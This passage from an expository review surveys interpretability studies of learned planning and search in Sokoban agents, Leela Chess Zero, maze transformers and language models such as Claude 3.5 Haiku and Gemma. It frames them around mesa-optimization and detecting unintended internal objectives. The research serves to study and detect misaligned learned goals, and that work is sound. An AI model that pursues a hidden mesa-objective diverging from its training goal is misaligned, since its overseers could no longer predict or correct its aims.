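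Even so, this is closer to what the regression studies looked for than any comparison with fine-tuning. Demircan and colleagues chose a specific intermediate quantity that a particular algorithm needs, found something like it in a model trained to predict text, and changed the model's behavior by interfering with it. The learning from errors that they found does not involve search, because a Q-learner picks the action with the highest stored value without simulating what would happen next.

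## Game-playing networks: the search for learned look-ahead

Look-ahead is easier to detect in a network that plays a game than in one that writes text. The rules of a game determine which position follows each move, so a researcher can read a predicted move from the network and check it against the move that comes ten turns later. People also know how to write game programs that plan, so researchers know to look for candidate moves, the positions they lead to, and scores for those positions.

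Designers can also leave all of these parts out. In model-free reinforcement learning, an agent learns from reward without a simulator of the game to consult. Its network takes in the current situation and outputs an action, so any planning it does must have come from training. Hubinger and colleagues' guess about chess concerned a network of this kind.

### Planning-like behavior in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares in a walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner is stuck there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The standard levels have four boxes and four targets in an eight-by-eight playable area. A program generates hundreds of thousands of these levels, so memorizing solutions does not help.

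Guez, Mirza and colleagues published *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, their work on these levels, in January 2019, some months before "Risks from Learned Optimization" appeared. Their network, DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), is recurrent, and its memory has the same layout as the board. The memory holds a list of numbers for each square, which the network updates mainly from the numbers for neighboring squares. The best version has three layers and runs through them three times before each move, with each run called a tick. The memory carries over from one move to the next.

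Hubinger and colleagues defined optimizers by their internals, but Guez and colleagues deliberately defined planning by an agent's behavior. They measured whether the agent could handle new situations, learn from little data, and use extra time. They also compared DRC with other designs, some with a built-in structure for planning. The table gives the percentage of new levels each design solved.

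| Network | After 20 million training steps | After 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| DRC | 80 | 99 |
| ResNet (a deep feed-forward network) | 14 | 96 |
| Ordinary recurrent network, without the board layout | 5 | 74 |
| I2A (built to simulate future moves) | 21 | 84 |
| Value iteration network (built to mirror a planning algorithm) | 12 | 56 |

DRC also generalized to levels with more boxes than its training levels had. Its performance fell by 3.5% with seven boxes instead of four, whereas an earlier study had reported a 34% loss for I2A.

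To test whether trained agents could use extra time, the researchers made them stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. DRC then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, while the ordinary recurrent network did not improve. This result counts against the simplest alternative to planning, a fixed set of rules of thumb, which would give the same answer after ten steps as after one. It does not establish search, though, because DRC updates each square mostly from its neighbors and may need several ticks just to carry information across the board.

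The table gives qualified support to the 2019 argument that memory makes search easier to learn. DRC has memory and did best, but the ordinary recurrent network also has memory and did much worse than the ResNet, which has none. Guez and colleagues concluded that capacity, repeated computation and a memory laid out like the board all contributed. They found that the agent behaves as if it had candidate plans, an evaluation and an objective, but they did not look inside the network to check whether it has them.

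### Reading plans out of the network

Two groups later studied the internals of DRC networks at about the same time. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

For the first condition, they trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each answer is up, down, left, right or never. Each probe's input is only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for that square, so the probe is too small to solve the puzzle on its own. As a check, they trained the same kind of probe on the raw board, and it did far worse. When they drew the predictions for all the squares as arrows, the arrows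 usually formed routes from boxes to targets.

In these drawings, several routes grew in parallel from tick to tick, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Bush and colleagues compared this to bidirectional search, a standard algorithm that works from both ends of a problem. In some levels the arrows first traced a short route that was blocked, then switched to a longer one. Bush and colleagues interpreted this as the network evaluating its plans. But the evidence is a set of examples, and a network that corrected its plan by a learned rule, without scoring alternatives, might produce similar drawings.

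The evidence that the plans affect behavior is stronger. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long path to the boxes. They edited the network's memory, adding the pattern that the probe associates with "never" to squares along the short path and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long path. The agent took the long path and solved the level in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they edited. With random patterns of the same size, it did so in about 30% of cases. In 200 similar levels that tested the route of a box, the success rate was 56% for edits to the first layer and 81% for edits to the third, against 32% and 4% with random patterns.

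During training, the network's ability to benefit from extra time appeared only once the probes could read its plans reliably. This links the behavior that Guez and colleagues measured to something inside the network. The procedure does not test for an objective.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC and cited mesa-optimization as a reason. They hoped that learning how a network represents plans and objectives would help researchers detect unintended goals. They also distinguished plans from search, which Bush and colleagues had combined. They defined a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as generating several plans, predicting how each would turn out, and selecting the one with the highest value.

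The researchers found strong evidence that the network forms plans. Their probe for box directions predicted pushes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. They ran their interventions on difficult standard levels instead of specially built ones. Editing the network's memory changed the direction of a push as intended in 49% of cases. The rate was 82.5% when a case counted as a success if the edit worked for any of the three other directions. Many failures came from edits that would have pushed a box into a dead end.

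Giving their network six extra time steps also raised its success rate by 4.7%. In the levels it solved only with the extra steps, the network would otherwise have pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early, which could block the other boxes.

The trained agent also sometimes walked in a circle near the start of a level, touching no boxes, although every step reduced its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that the circling bought computing time, and tested this in several ways:

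- The plans that the probe read at the start of a circle were worse than usual at that point in a level, and they improved about 60% faster per step during the circle than at other times.
- Making the agent wait for six steps before it began removed about 75% of the circles in the first five steps.
- The researchers trained new networks that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. These networks replaced many of the circling steps with standing still.

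The agents learned to give up reward for more computation, although training did not reward delay itself. One would expect this if run-time computation helps them, but it does not show what they compute.

Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search. They found no representation of a plan's value in the network. The extra time the network needed on a level also did not correlate with the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine to solve it. They saw plans change, but found no sign that the network held several plans at once or had a mechanism for choosing between them. Two groups with full access to similar networks therefore agreed that the networks had plans that drove their behavior, but disagreed about whether they searched.

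### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) partly settled the disagreement in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They examined the weights of the network trained in 2024 and did not need probes, because many of the stored numbers had a plain meaning. Each layer keeps 32 grids of numbers, called channels, each laid out like the board. In a box-down channel, for example, a high number on a square means that a box on that square will be pushed down. They call channels of this kind path channels, and classified 59 of the network's 96 channels as such.

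The weights that update the channels are small grids called kernels, which compute a square's new number from the old numbers around it. The following level is a simplified version of one that the researchers used. It has nine open squares in three rows, A B C, D E F and G H I, with enough free floor around them for the agent to get behind the box. The box is on A and the target is on I. Two routes are equally short: down twice and right twice, through D, G and H, or right twice and down twice, through B, C and F. (Routes that turn in the middle, at E, are left out, as are the up and left channels.)

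| Stage | Box-down channel is active on | Box-right channel is active on |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A, F | A, H |
| After extension | A, D, C, F | A, B, G, H |
| After selection | A, D | G, H |

At the start, kernels that read the picture of the board activate the path channels next to important objects. The box on A could go down or right, so the down and right channels both become active there. A box could enter the target on I by moving down from F or right from H, so those squares become active too.

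**Extension.** Plan-extension kernels lengthen these fragments one square at a time. Down on A produces down on D, and, working backward from the target, right on H produces right on G. A second type makes turns, so down on D also produces right on G, where the two fragments meet. The same happens along the other route. Kernels for straight lines have larger weights than those for turns, so routes tend to go straight until something blocks them.

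Without a stopping mechanism, the kernels would extend "right" from H onto the target square and beyond. Channels that mark targets, together with the kernels that read the board, cancel the extension by adding negative numbers there. Walls have the same effect.

Both routes now lead away from A, and the box can follow only one. The short-term path channels inhibit each other on the same square through negative weights, so the slightly stronger one grows while the other weakens. In the level the researchers tested, the two were almost tied, and a small asymmetry in the weights favored the downward route. When the researchers set the weights between the two channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

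To push the box from A, the agent must stand above A and move down. The agent-movement channels copy the box-down signal shifted one square up, and a few other channels select the move for the agent's current square. Once the agent has pushed the box to D, the new board image cancels the signal on A, and the rest of the route remains.

The same kernels also undo bad routes. If a fragment runs into a wall, the negative number at the wall spreads back along the fragment and weakens it, which lets an alternative grow. When the researchers made the numbers near the wall positive in one large level, the network drew its route through the wall.

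The network needs the path channels for most of what it does. When Taufeeque and colleagues erased the memory of all 59 path channels at each step, so that the network had to rebuild them from the current picture, it solved 57.6% fewer levels. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced the number of levels solved by 10.5%. Editing individual path channels also changed the agent's moves more reliably than editing along the directions found by the earlier probes. Four more networks trained from different random starting points developed the same kinds of channels and kernels, so the mechanism does not seem to be specific to one training run.

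This is far better evidence of candidate plans than the earlier studies had, because both routes are visible in the same memory at the same time and a known set of weights selects between them. It also revises the 2024 conclusion. The researchers could not find a stored value for each plan then, and no such value exists as a separate number. Each route's value is the strength of its own activation, which targets raise and obstacles lower. Taufeeque and colleagues compare these activations to Q-values.

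An objective is harder to identify. The network's training reward included a penalty for each step, and the network usually prefers short routes, as one would expect. But its activations do not decrease with a route's length. Short routes normally prevail because the kernels extend every route at the same speed, so the short ones connect first. The researchers tested this by writing two unfinished routes into the network's memory, with full lengths of 13 and 7 squares, each stopping two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route. When they stopped the longer route three squares short, the network chose the shorter one.

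So the network's internal criterion is roughly "take whichever route connects first and most strongly", and on ordinary levels this leads to the same choices as the training reward. Researchers had to tamper with the network's memory to make the two lead to different choices. This is an example of the 2019 distinction between an internal criterion and the objective that produced it, in a network that researchers can examine from the inside. The criterion is also spread over many kernels. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that they have found an agentic mesa-optimizer, but whether it qualifies depends on how strictly one reads "explicitly represented".

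The account does not explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the chosen route for no apparent reason. It also covers only DRC, whose board-shaped memory and local kernels suit this way of building routes. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a ResNet, and the 2024 study found a plan in a ResNet that affected its behavior. A network therefore does not need memory between moves to represent a plan in Sokoban, though nobody has described a ResNet's mechanism in this much detail.

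### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

The 2019 guess was about chess, which is a harder test because an opponent chooses every second move. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero, then the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. The full engine uses Monte Carlo tree search, but they removed the search and kept only the network that proposes moves, a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each legal move in one forward pass. Playing this way, it reached a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess.

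The network treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so every square has its own vector in every layer. This let the researchers investigate which squares' vectors hold information about future moves.

They began with 900,000 puzzles, each with a single winning first move and a known best continuation. They threw out the puzzles that a weaker version of Leela could solve, because rules of thumb might be enough for those, and also the ones that Leela itself got wrong. That left about 22,500. In one of these, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White moves a rook to h4, checkmate. The first move makes sense only because of the third. (A move here is one player's turn, so the third move is White's next.)

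#### Patching, attention heads and probes

For activation patching, the researchers needed a second position that differed slightly from the first. They made small random changes to the board, such as adding or removing a piece, and kept those that greatly changed Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network. They then patched activations from the altered position into the original, one square and one layer at a time, and measured how much the probability of the right move fell.

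In the early layers, only the altered square mattered much. In the last layers, the square where the first move lands mattered, which is g6 in the example. In between, the square where the third move lands, h4, mattered most. Copying over that square's activations in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Copying over those of the most influential remaining square lowered them by only 0.55.

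A single attention head in layer 12 appears to carry this information back to the first move. In about 30% of puzzles, its largest attention weight links the first move's landing square to the third move's. Jenner and colleagues set that one weight, out of about 1.5 million in the network, to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5, equivalent to a drop in probability from 50% to 18% or less.

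Other heads seem to work out what the third move would achieve. Each head's attention follows the moves of a particular piece, such as a knight or a rook. The researchers took the heads that matched the piece being moved and blocked them from carrying information out of the third move's landing square. In the example, this would stop the network from registering what a rook on h4 does. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, while blocking heads for other pieces had little effect.

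A probe could predict the third move from the network's activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same probe on a network with random weights.

These results are consistent, and patching and blocking show that the network uses the information. But the results concern only one line of play. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether Leela compares several lines, which they would call search, and they did not look for an objective. They also selected positions where look-ahead was most likely. In 83% of these, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually because the first move was a sacrifice. The results were weaker in the other positions.

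#### Longer lines and alternative moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied the same methods to longer lines on the same network. The landing square of the fifth move affected Leela's choice in most types of puzzle. The probe's accuracy fell for moves further ahead. For the seventh move it was low, though still above that of a random network, so seven moves ahead seems to be near the limit.

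Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. The head in layer 12 responded most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the player's next move landed on a different square, whether this happened on moves one to three or later in the line. The head also mattered more in puzzles that end in checkmate, while another head in the same layer mattered more in the others. The reuse of one mechanism at different depths resembles a general procedure for looking ahead, but its dependence on which squares coincide and whether mate is near also resembles a collection of specialized patterns. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

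The experiment most relevant to search used 609 puzzles with two about equally good first moves, between which Leela split its probability. Overwriting the activations on the third-move square of one line with copied ones often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other line. Leela therefore represents something about the later moves of both lines, which answers the question about alternatives that Jenner and colleagues had left open.

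It is less clear that the network compares the lines. Leela's move probabilities add up to one, so anything that lowers the probability of one of two leading moves will raise the other's, even if the network processes the two lines separately. Cruz found that the head in layer 12 carried information back within each line without mixing the lines. The network therefore represents candidate plans, and later moves count for or against a first move, but the only comparison demonstrated is the one that results from the probabilities having to add up to one. In a network that plays Sokoban, by contrast, researchers found the weights that make one route suppress another.

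Look-ahead can also be present without deciding the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the analyses by Jenner and colleagues on what it calls forgotten puzzles, to test whether look-ahead fails in them or works normally but something else decides the move. According to its subtitle, learned priors override look-ahead. If so, the network's choice comes from a mixture of processes, and finding a planning process inside a network is not enough to predict what the network will do.

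#### What Leela says about the 2019 guess

Leela supports the guess that a strong chess network would look ahead internally, but Hubinger and colleagues described a different experiment, using a deep Q-network, which learns from the rewards of its own play. Jenner and colleagues note that their version of Leela learned by imitating the output of tree searches that an earlier model had run. Training a network to predict the results of search directly favors approximating the search process. Guez and colleagues asked in 2019 whether a network trained to copy a planner almost perfectly should count as planning. The 2019 definition of mesa-optimization does not exclude such a network on the basis of how it was trained.

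Still, the network could have imitated the searches with rules of thumb alone, and on the difficult puzzles it did not. Another 2019 claim was that built-in search leaves a network with less to gain from developing its own. Leela's network normally works inside a tree search and developed some look-ahead anyway, which suggests that external search does not remove the incentive. This does not contradict the claim, which was only that learned search becomes less likely. This version of Leela has no memory, since it starts afresh from each position, and its look-ahead is shallow. That is consistent with the idea that memory helps, though no one has compared it with a similar chess network that has memory.

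### Mazes and the question of the objective

Two projects on mazes came closer to examining what a network is looking for. Shah, Ivanitskiy and colleagues trained small transformers, similar in design to GPT-2, to find the shortest path through a maze, and presented the work as a way to study mesa-optimization. The prompt lists the connections between cells, a starting cell and a target, and the network writes out the path one cell at a time. The mazes contain no loops, so only one path is correct.

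They hoped to find out whether a network trained on mazes searches, and if so, whether that search could be given a new target. They also wanted to see if the network would learn the wrong goal. If the target was always in the top right corner during training, the network might learn to go to that corner and keep doing so when the target moved. This would turn the door example from 2019 into an experiment. They warned that sophisticated search could be hard to distinguish from crude rules that work well enough on mazes, and that small transformers might be unable to learn search at all.

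The project mainly produced evidence about how these networks represent a maze. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) group it with studies that identify concepts inside game-playing networks without analyzing the algorithm that uses them. It did not establish that the networks contain a set of candidate paths or a way of evaluating them, so it could not isolate an objective. Its design drew more on the idea of mesa-optimization than that of any other study described here, but it revealed less about search than the Sokoban work, which began with a question about planning.

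Turner and colleagues studied a policy network trained by reinforcement learning to move through mazes. Its behavior looked less like the pursuit of one goal than the product of several drives, whose influence varied with the situation. The finding concerns what steers the network, not candidate plans, and it fits poorly with the 2019 assumption of a coherent mesa-objective. One can still write down a behavioral objective for such a network, but it would have to specify which drive matters where, and it might be little more than a description of what the network does.

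## Language models: evidence of planning ahead in text

Ordinary text, unlike a chess puzzle, has no known best continuation, so researchers ask how a language model's activations at one point relate to the words it writes later. This relationship can have several causes. When a model reads "The capital of Texas", its activations may contain information about Austin because Texas and Austin often appear together. A model may also compute something before it is needed, such as adding up the figures in a table before reaching the sentence that uses the total. Or it may represent several possible continuations, compare them, and write the one that scores best. Only the last of these would be search in the 2019 sense, but a probe could predict later words in all three cases.

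### Leftover information and preparation for later tokens

In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) distinguished "breadcrumbs", information that a model computes to predict the next token and that happens to help later, from "pre-caching", computation that helps with later tokens but not the next one. To tell the two apart, they devised a training method that allows only breadcrumbs.

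In ordinary training, the loss adds up the prediction errors at every position in a text. Later positions use the activations of earlier ones through attention, so gradient descent adjusts what the network computes at word 5 partly to reduce the error at word 20. Wu and colleagues removed that part of the gradient and called the result myopic training. The computation at each position is then trained only to predict the next token, although later positions can still use its results. The myopia gap, their term for how much better an ordinary model predicts than a myopic one, measures how much the ordinary model gains by preparing for later tokens.

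One study used a task in which preparing ahead helps. At each position, a two-layer transformer receives a random number x and a yes-or-no flag. The correct output is x if the flag is no, and the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers if it is yes. The sine of the current number is useless at its own position, but a network that computes it there only has to add up ten stored results later. A network that waits has to compute ten sines in a single layer.

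When the flag was yes 30% of the time, the loss was 0.003 with ordinary training and 1.03 with myopic training. Always answering zero would have given a loss of 1.26. The ordinarily trained networks computed sines in advance even when the flag was yes only 1% of the time and about 90% of the sines were never needed. Their loss in that case was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for myopic training. Probes also found the sine of the current number in the activations after the first layer.

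On natural text, the effect was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained networks of GPT-2's smallest design, with 124 million weights, from scratch.

| Network | Loss on new text |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

Access to earlier positions lowered the loss by 2.05 in the ordinary network and by 1.93 in the myopic one, so breadcrumbs alone gave about 94% of the benefit. Preparing for later tokens also did little harm to predicting the next one. A network that only had to predict the next token, because a separate frozen model supplied its past activations, reached a loss of 3.26.

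"Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?" compared ordinary training with myopic training, which gives a model no incentive to prepare for later tokens. The performance gap between the two grew with size in the open Pythia models, tested from 14 million to 2.8 billion weights. There was too little data to train the larger models from scratch, so their training started from checkpoints already trained in the ordinary way, which makes the size of these gaps harder to interpret. All the texts were only 64 tokens long, too short to reward preparation for anything distant.

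Pre-caching is not search, because a model that stores a sine value for later use does not compare alternatives. The myopia gap is still a useful baseline for the findings that follow, because it shows how much forward-looking information a model can contain without being trained to prepare it.

### Reading the next paragraph from the activations

In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) looked further ahead, at whole paragraphs. They defined a model as planning at this scale if its activations contain decodable information about a paragraph before the model writes that paragraph.

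The researchers tested two decoding methods on Llama-3.2-3B, a Meta model with 3 billion weights. In the first, they saved the model's activations at the blank line between two paragraphs, copied them into a prompt containing only a blank line, and let the model continue. In the second, they trained a linear map from the activations to the vector that a separate program, SONAR, uses to represent a passage of text, and SONAR turned the vector back into words. They then compared the resulting paragraphs with the one the model had originally written, scoring similarity of meaning on a scale where 1 is identical.

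| Source of the new paragraph | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|
| Blank prompt | 0.20 |
| Copied activations | 0.43 |
| First five tokens of the original paragraph | 0.50 |
| Linear map and SONAR | 0.55 |
| All of the preceding text | 0.82 |

The activations were therefore about as useful as seeing the next five tokens. They captured the paragraph's subject better than its details. The linear map produced a paragraph in a related field or closer 76% of the time, but the paragraph shared details, including some supporting facts, only 3% of the time, compared with 15% for the copied activations.

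Most of this information appears late. In Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with 9 billion weights, the similarity of the decoded text to the next paragraph's topic averaged 0.12 just before the paragraph break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. At the break, the model has to predict the first word of the new paragraph, which it can hardly do without the topic, so breadcrumbs would explain the result. An attempt to decode an outline of the whole answer from the end of the user's question recovered little detail. It recovered the general subject, which the question already gives, in about half of cases.

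In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say a model is planning only if the information it holds about later text causes what it goes on to write. Being able to decode that information is not enough, because a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on is easy to predict many tokens ahead, but counting in twos takes no planning.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) reported the first evidence of that kind for text in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. They trained a transcoder, an auxiliary network that imitates parts of the model using features that are mostly inactive and tend to stand for one concept each. They could then trace which features activate which others, and turn features up or down.

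In one prompt, Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The second line had to rhyme with "grab it" and make sense after the first. According to Anthropic's summary, the team had guessed that Claude wrote such lines word by word, in which case the rhyme would become active only when the last word was due.

Features for two rhyming words, "rabbit" and "habit", were active on the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. The researchers then changed these features and let Claude write.

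| Change at the line break | Second line |
|---|---|
| None | "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" |
| Suppress "rabbit" | "His hunger was a powerful habit" |
| Add "green" | A line that ends in "green" and does not rhyme |

When "rabbit" was suppressed, Claude changed the words leading up to the rhyme to suit the new ending, so the features at the line break influenced the whole line. If Claude had picked the rhyme only on reaching the end of the line, the suppression might have changed the last word, but "like a starving" would have stayed.

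Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, note that the evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one closed model, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiment on it. Transcoders also take a lot of compute to train.

This is the best evidence from text that a model represents more than one candidate at a time, although it is weaker than the evidence of competing routes in Sokoban. The word "carrot" may have favored "rabbit" by simple association, since "rabbit" fits both the sound and the subject, while "habit" fits only the sound. Claude would then write "rabbit" because the features for that word were stronger, without working out how a line with each ending would go. One would expect suppressing "rabbit" to produce "habit" whether or not Claude had worked out both lines.

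### Planning and improvisation in a smaller model

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned the rhyme experiment into a general test. They look for features of a sparse autoencoder that are active before the model writes some later token, and apply two criteria:

- **Future-token encoding:** when translated into vocabulary, the feature promotes the later token.
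- **Precursor influence:** subtracting the feature and letting the model write on changes the next token, changes at least one of the tokens in between, and removes the later token from the text.

A feature that meets both criteria counts as planning. If it encodes the later token but only has an effect immediately before that token, the model is improvising. Nainani and colleagues leave a case undecided if the subtraction produces nonsense, or if the later token already appears in the prompt, since the model may just be attending to it.

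Because the test requires the next token to change, the result depends on which prediction is tested. Claude's line begins "His hunger was" whether or not "rabbit" is suppressed, and the first difference is the fourth word, where "like" becomes "a". A test of the first word alone would have missed the plan. Nainani and colleagues allowed for this by testing each prediction in the line up to the rhyme.

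The researchers applied the test to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 2 billion weights, in its base version (trained only to predict text) and its instruction-tuned version (trained further to follow requests). Given the carrot line, the tuned model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Nothing in the model met both criteria. Features for the sounds in "grab it" and for compulsion ("had to", "must") combined late, and the features that promote "habit" had an effect only at the final word. A good rhyme therefore doesn't show that a model planned ahead, and two models can solve the same prompt in different ways.

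The researchers also tested 60 short Python programming problems that the tuned model had solved. They classified 13 solutions as planned and 11 as improvised, and could not classify the other 36. In one planned solution, the model sorts a list of pairs by their second element, which Python numbers 1. It writes the name of the list, then a comma, then an instruction to sort by element 1. The comma makes sense only if something will follow it, and a feature promoting "1" was active before the comma. When the researchers subtracted that feature, the model closed the bracket instead of adding the comma, so the code sorted the list in the default way and failed the tests.

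The base model solved all 11 of the improvised problems but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. In one failure, it had to write the formula for the tetrahedral numbers (the numbers of balls in triangular pyramids), n(n+1)(n+2)/6. It had features promoting the "2" and others promoting a minus sign, and it wrote a wrong formula with the minus sign. Subtracting the minus-sign features produced the correct formula. Nainani and colleagues describe the two sets of features as competing plans and conclude that instruction tuning refines planning without creating it.

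The competing plans resemble Claude's "rabbit" and "habit". In both cases, two continuations are active and one prevails, but nobody has found a step that evaluates them. A bad choice at such a step would explain the model's mistake here, but so would a stronger learned association with the wrong formula. More than half of the problems are unclassified, so the counts are weak evidence of how often the model plans.

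### Whether planning grows with model size

Hanna and Ameisen divide planning into two parts. In forward planning, a representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the same representation causes the model to write words that lead up to that word. In their simplest case, the model plans one word ahead. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, an online discussion of Anthropic's research, gives an example that is not in the team's paper. To answer "An astronomer" rather than "A astronomer", Claude has to choose the noun before the article.

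Hanna and Ameisen gave five models from the Qwen-3 family, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The two smallest always continued with "a". Only the largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. In the larger models, features for "accountant" were active before the article. Turning these features off made "an" less likely. In cases where a model had failed, multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely, even in the middle-sized models. The middle-sized models seem to have part of the mechanism but not to use it reliably.

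When writing couplets, the models planned further ahead but used little of the information they had. Hanna and Ameisen weakened the features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line and strengthened those for another sound. In an example of forward planning, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, a reasonable rate given that the best of them rhymed correctly only about 60% of the time without intervention.

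To test for backward planning, researchers had a model write lines under an intervention that pushed it toward a new rhyme. They then removed the last word of each line and had the model choose an ending again under the same intervention. They did the same with lines the model had written without the intervention. The new rhyme appeared equally often in both cases, so the changed words in the middle of the lines had not made it more likely.

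Internally, the models usually generated most of the second line without regard to the rhyme, detected that the line was nearly over, and then retrieved the sound from the end of the first line. In a minority of couplets, features for a particular word became active slightly earlier and prepared a phrase, such as "in the night".

Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models of up to 32 billion weights and concluded more broadly that planning is universal in models with at least a billion weights, though weaker in the small ones. For each pair of rhyme sounds, they averaged the difference between a model's activations on first lines with one ending and with the other, then added this difference at the end of a new first line. Without this change, Gemma-2-9B continued a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered toward "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed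 in a golden light". They also deleted the first line and the final word of the couplets and asked the model to finish what was left. All the models supplied a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. After "bathed in a golden", "light" is a likely next word whether the model chose it at the beginning of the line or three words before the end. Short lead-ins like "in the night" are therefore enough to pass the test of Maar and colleagues. Hanna and Ameisen also kept the first line in the prompt, where it continued to favor the original rhyme.

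Many of the steering results also do not clearly show planning, because most of the 23 models responded strongly only to changes at the last word of the first line, which sets the rhyme. Changing the activations at that word is much like changing the word itself, so even a model that picks its rhyme at the last moment would respond. Changes at the line break, where Claude's candidate rhymes were active, are more informative. Maar and colleagues found a pronounced effect there only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B.

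Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, used probes to look for planning in three model families, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3. In all three, the probes predicted the coming rhyme better from the line break than from the words after it, and this advantage grew with model size. In Gemma-3, it rose from 0.11 at 1 billion weights to 0.38 at 27 billion. In ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing common words.

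Ma and Rui then patched in activations from a prompt with a different rhyme. Patching the line break changed the rhyme in up to 63% of Gemma-3-27B's completions. Around layer 30 of this model, the rhyme stops depending on the last word of the first line and starts depending on the line break, mostly through five attention heads. The same intervention had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, although the probes had detected the rhyme in those models too. These models kept using the first line's last word throughout the second line.

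This result shows unusually clearly that a model can contain information without using it. It also complicates the idea that planning simply increases with model size. Larger models contain more information about upcoming text, but a 27-billion-parameter model uses it at the line break and a 70-billion-parameter model does not, so its use depends on something other than size.

### Goal words and objectives

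In the rhyme experiments, researchers could replace the word or sound that a line was going to end on, and in the clearest cases the model wrote a line that led to the replacement. The target word is one of the candidates, whereas an objective in the 2019 sense is the criterion that selects among them. Still, the result resembles giving a search process a new target, and whether a system can be redirected in this way matters in the dispute over what counts as an optimizer.

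For a couplet, the criterion might be that the line should rhyme and make sense. Researchers infer this from what the model writes, so it is a behavioral objective. To demonstrate a mesa-objective, they would have to find where the model represents the criterion and change it without changing the candidate words. The model would then consider "rabbit" and "habit" as before but prefer, for example, the less sensible line. None of these experiments does this. The work on myopic training measures a loss, ParaScopes decodes topics, and the rhyme and programming studies add or remove particular words.

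Pochinkov and colleagues credit a project on hidden goals, a companion to the Claude study, with showing that models can represent goal states that guide their writing. Whether models use such states to compare candidates is a separate question. Hanna and Ameisen explain why this is hard to investigate with their method, which traces a circuit back from a particular output token. A hidden goal may influence a whole answer without determining any one word, so researchers would have to trace back from something more general, such as the decision to make a suggestion, and they have rarely tried.

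### Search in one pass and search in writing

Kambhampati and colleagues argued in 2024 that a system that takes constant time per token, as a language model does, cannot do principled reasoning on its own. Maar and colleagues accept that the argument applies to planning inside the activations, but reply that a model may still plan by simpler heuristics, as people do when they speak. The limit is looser when the model writes text, since it can use that text as memory.

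A small informal experiment with GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, OpenAI models since replaced by newer ones, compared the two directly. The model received a list of pairs, each containing a position (counted from 0) and some digits, and had to find the pair whose digit at that position was largest.

| Pair | Position | Digits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3, 2, 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 2, 1, 3 | 2 |
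| C | 1 | 2, 3, 1 | 3 |

The answer is C. This is a small but complete search. Both models did best when they could write out their reasoning. When they had to answer with a single letter, GPT-3.5-turbo failed, and GPT-4-turbo had some success only when the instructions came before the list, because it could then score each pair while reading it.

One reason to expect this is that a network cannot run several candidates through the same weights one after another within a single position. It needs three copies of the scoring circuit to score three pairs at once, whereas over several positions the same weights can score a different pair at each. However, the models also had trouble finding a single digit when the question came after the pair, so the failure may have been in the lookup and not in the comparison. The prompts were also not carefully tuned.

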